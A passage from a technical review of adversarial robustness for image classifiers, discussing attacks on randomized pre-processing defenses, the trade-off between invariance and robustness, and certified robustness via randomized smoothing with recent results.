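In a separate experiment with a DINO encoder, averaging reduced the distance between the features of clean and attacked pictures from 12.30 to 5.29 with 9 copies and to 2.64 (21% of the original) with 49. The reduction with 49 copies is larger than would be possible with the correlations above. Lao and colleagues don't describe this attack as adaptive, so the shifts may also have disrupted a perturbation fitted to the unshifted picture. Averaging might also bring the features of different clean pictures closer together, which would make the smaller distance less meaningful.

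A defender could try to lower the correlation through training. The separation losses in DRIFT do roughly this for the gradients of its filters.

### Too little randomness to stop PGD

Randomizing the transformations often adds little uncertainty for the attacker. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier successful attacks on five defenses without expectation over transformation (EOT), using a single random draw per step and, in some cases, more or smaller steps. The table shows the number of gradients computed and how often the attack succeeded.

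| Defense | With averaging | Without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 1,000 gradients, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 200 gradients, 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 gradients, 100% | 500 gradients, 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 gradients, 100% | 40,000 gradients, 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 4,000 gradients, 100% | 4,000 gradients, 96.1% |

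k-winners-take-all isn't random, but the earlier attack on it averaged gradients over random perturbations.

Ordinary PGD works against randomized transformations because it averages over random draws as it runs. If each step is small and uses a new draw, the errors from different draws partly cancel over many steps. When PGD failed in the original tests of these defenses, the cause was therefore often too few steps or a poor step size.

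Averaging does help attacks against stronger randomness. When Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of ImageNet pictures. With 1,000 steps and one draw per step, which requires the same number of gradients, the attack succeeded on 34.8%.

### The trade-off with invariance

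Strong randomness also lowers clean accuracy, so defenders usually train the network on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. They call a classifier F invariant if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every input x. An invariant classifier gives the same answers with or without the defense, so the defense can't protect it.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with a one-dimensional problem. Two equally common classes have normally distributed values x, with means −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Gao and colleagues count robust accuracy only among points that the classifier got right before the attack. The last column of the table instead gives the share of all points that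 stay correct, which follows from the formulas in their Appendix.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as they define it | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, boundary at 0 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, boundary moved to 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Adding noise seems to raise robust accuracy by 11 points. Moving the boundary to fit the noisy data removes some of this gain, and the majority vote removes the rest because it restores the original classifier. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, robustness falls steadily as invariance rises.

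The last column shows that the defense made no additional points safe. It only caused errors on clean points, which the robust accuracy left out. This supports their conclusion that such defenses add no inherent robustness, but it also means the trade-off in this example comes entirely from how they measure robustness.

They found the same pattern in real networks. On Imagenette, they combined up to six transformations from the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) and attacked a ResNet-34 before and after training it on transformed pictures. Training raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gave a less extreme result, under a targeted attack at 8/255 with 100 steps and 20 draws per step:

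| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, before → after training | Attack success, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

The low success rates before training mean little, because a network with 10% to 15% accuracy on ten classes is close to guessing. After training, the attack still fails on most pictures at the three higher noise levels. Training therefore removed nearly all of BaRT's protection but left some of the protection that noise provided.

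The loss needn't be total, partly because invariance is defined over every possible input, including adversarial examples, whereas training produces it only on ordinary pictures. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for defenses in which the transformations change the network's answer only on attacked pictures. Test-time transformation ensembling needs the same behavior. A network trained with crops handles clean crops well but can still respond differently to attacked ones.

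### A guarantee from Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, invariance can itself be the source of protection. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier g that returns the class that a base classifier f predicts most often when the picture has random noise:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

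Suppose f returns the top class with probability p_A and the second most likely class with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's prediction can't change for any perturbation with an ℓ₂ length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The ℓ₂ length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

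The proof for two classes looks for the base classifier that would make the perturbation most harmful while still giving the top class a probability of p_A around x. This worst case turns out to have a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For this classifier, moving the picture by δ lowers the probability of the top class to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the top class's probability from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the prediction can change. Any other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the proof requires no assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

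Smoothing a linear classifier provably gives back the same classifier, as happened in the last row of Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional example. That example therefore leaves out curved decision boundaries, where smoothing can help.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound. Even if the network assigns all 1,000 copies to the same class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.23.

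On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using a classifier with 44% clean accuracy. These radii are small compared with the budgets in earlier sections. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224×224 color picture by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2. The radius of 0.64 from the example allows an attacker to change every value of such a picture by only about 0.4 brightness levels, or every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.9 levels.

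### Why filters and shifts don't get this guarantee

The guarantee depends on how much the distributions of noisy versions of the clean and attacked images overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.3, they overlap by 76%. The network's outputs on the shared part contribute equally to both images' class probabilities, so the probability of any class can differ by at most 24 percentage points.

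Shifts generally produce no such overlap, since the 49 shifted copies of an attacked picture normally all differ from the 49 copies of the clean one. In principle, a network could therefore classify every clean copy correctly and every attacked copy wrongly, even if the shifts are drawn at random. A feature filter has the same problem, since it turns the two pictures into two different feature maps without limiting how much the later layers' outputs can differ. A guarantee would need a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and Cohen and colleagues note that such limits tend to be very loose for large networks.

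*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work that used smoothing to certify predictions against rotation and translation. A certificate from smoothing over shifts covers an attacker who moves the image, but not one who changes its pixels.

A defender can also add Gaussian smoothing to a network with denoising blocks or translation averaging, because the theorem holds for any base classifier. The guarantee then comes from the noise, and denoising or averaging helps only if it makes predictions on noisy pictures more consistent. Translation averaging with 1,000 noisy copies and 49 shifts of each would run the early layers 49,000 times per picture.

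### Recent certification results

Researchers have since extended smoothing to other outputs. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction, by treating each map as a segmentation. This gives a separate guarantee for each pixel, which none of the dense-prediction defenses in the previous section provide.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly ten times faster certification. With perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, certified accuracy rises from 69.8% for the best earlier method to 86.1% at a radius of 0.5, and from 29.2% to 81.0% at a radius of 3.0. However, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, which the proof by Cohen and colleagues does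 not need. For an equally strict guarantee, the certificate would have to include a bound on the approximation's error.

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two for a network intrusion detector. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points, which the paper attributes to a conservative confidence bound. But the attacks were computed on a different model, so a stronger attack might close part of the gap. The attacks also limited the change to each feature separately, while the certificate limits the total length of the change, so the two figures don't cover the same set of perturbations.

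A valid certificate covers only the kind of change it was computed for. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that randomized smoothing guarantees a stable prediction under additive perturbations. An attacker who rotates the image or covers part of it can easily exceed a small ℓ₂ radius, and the certificate no longer applies.
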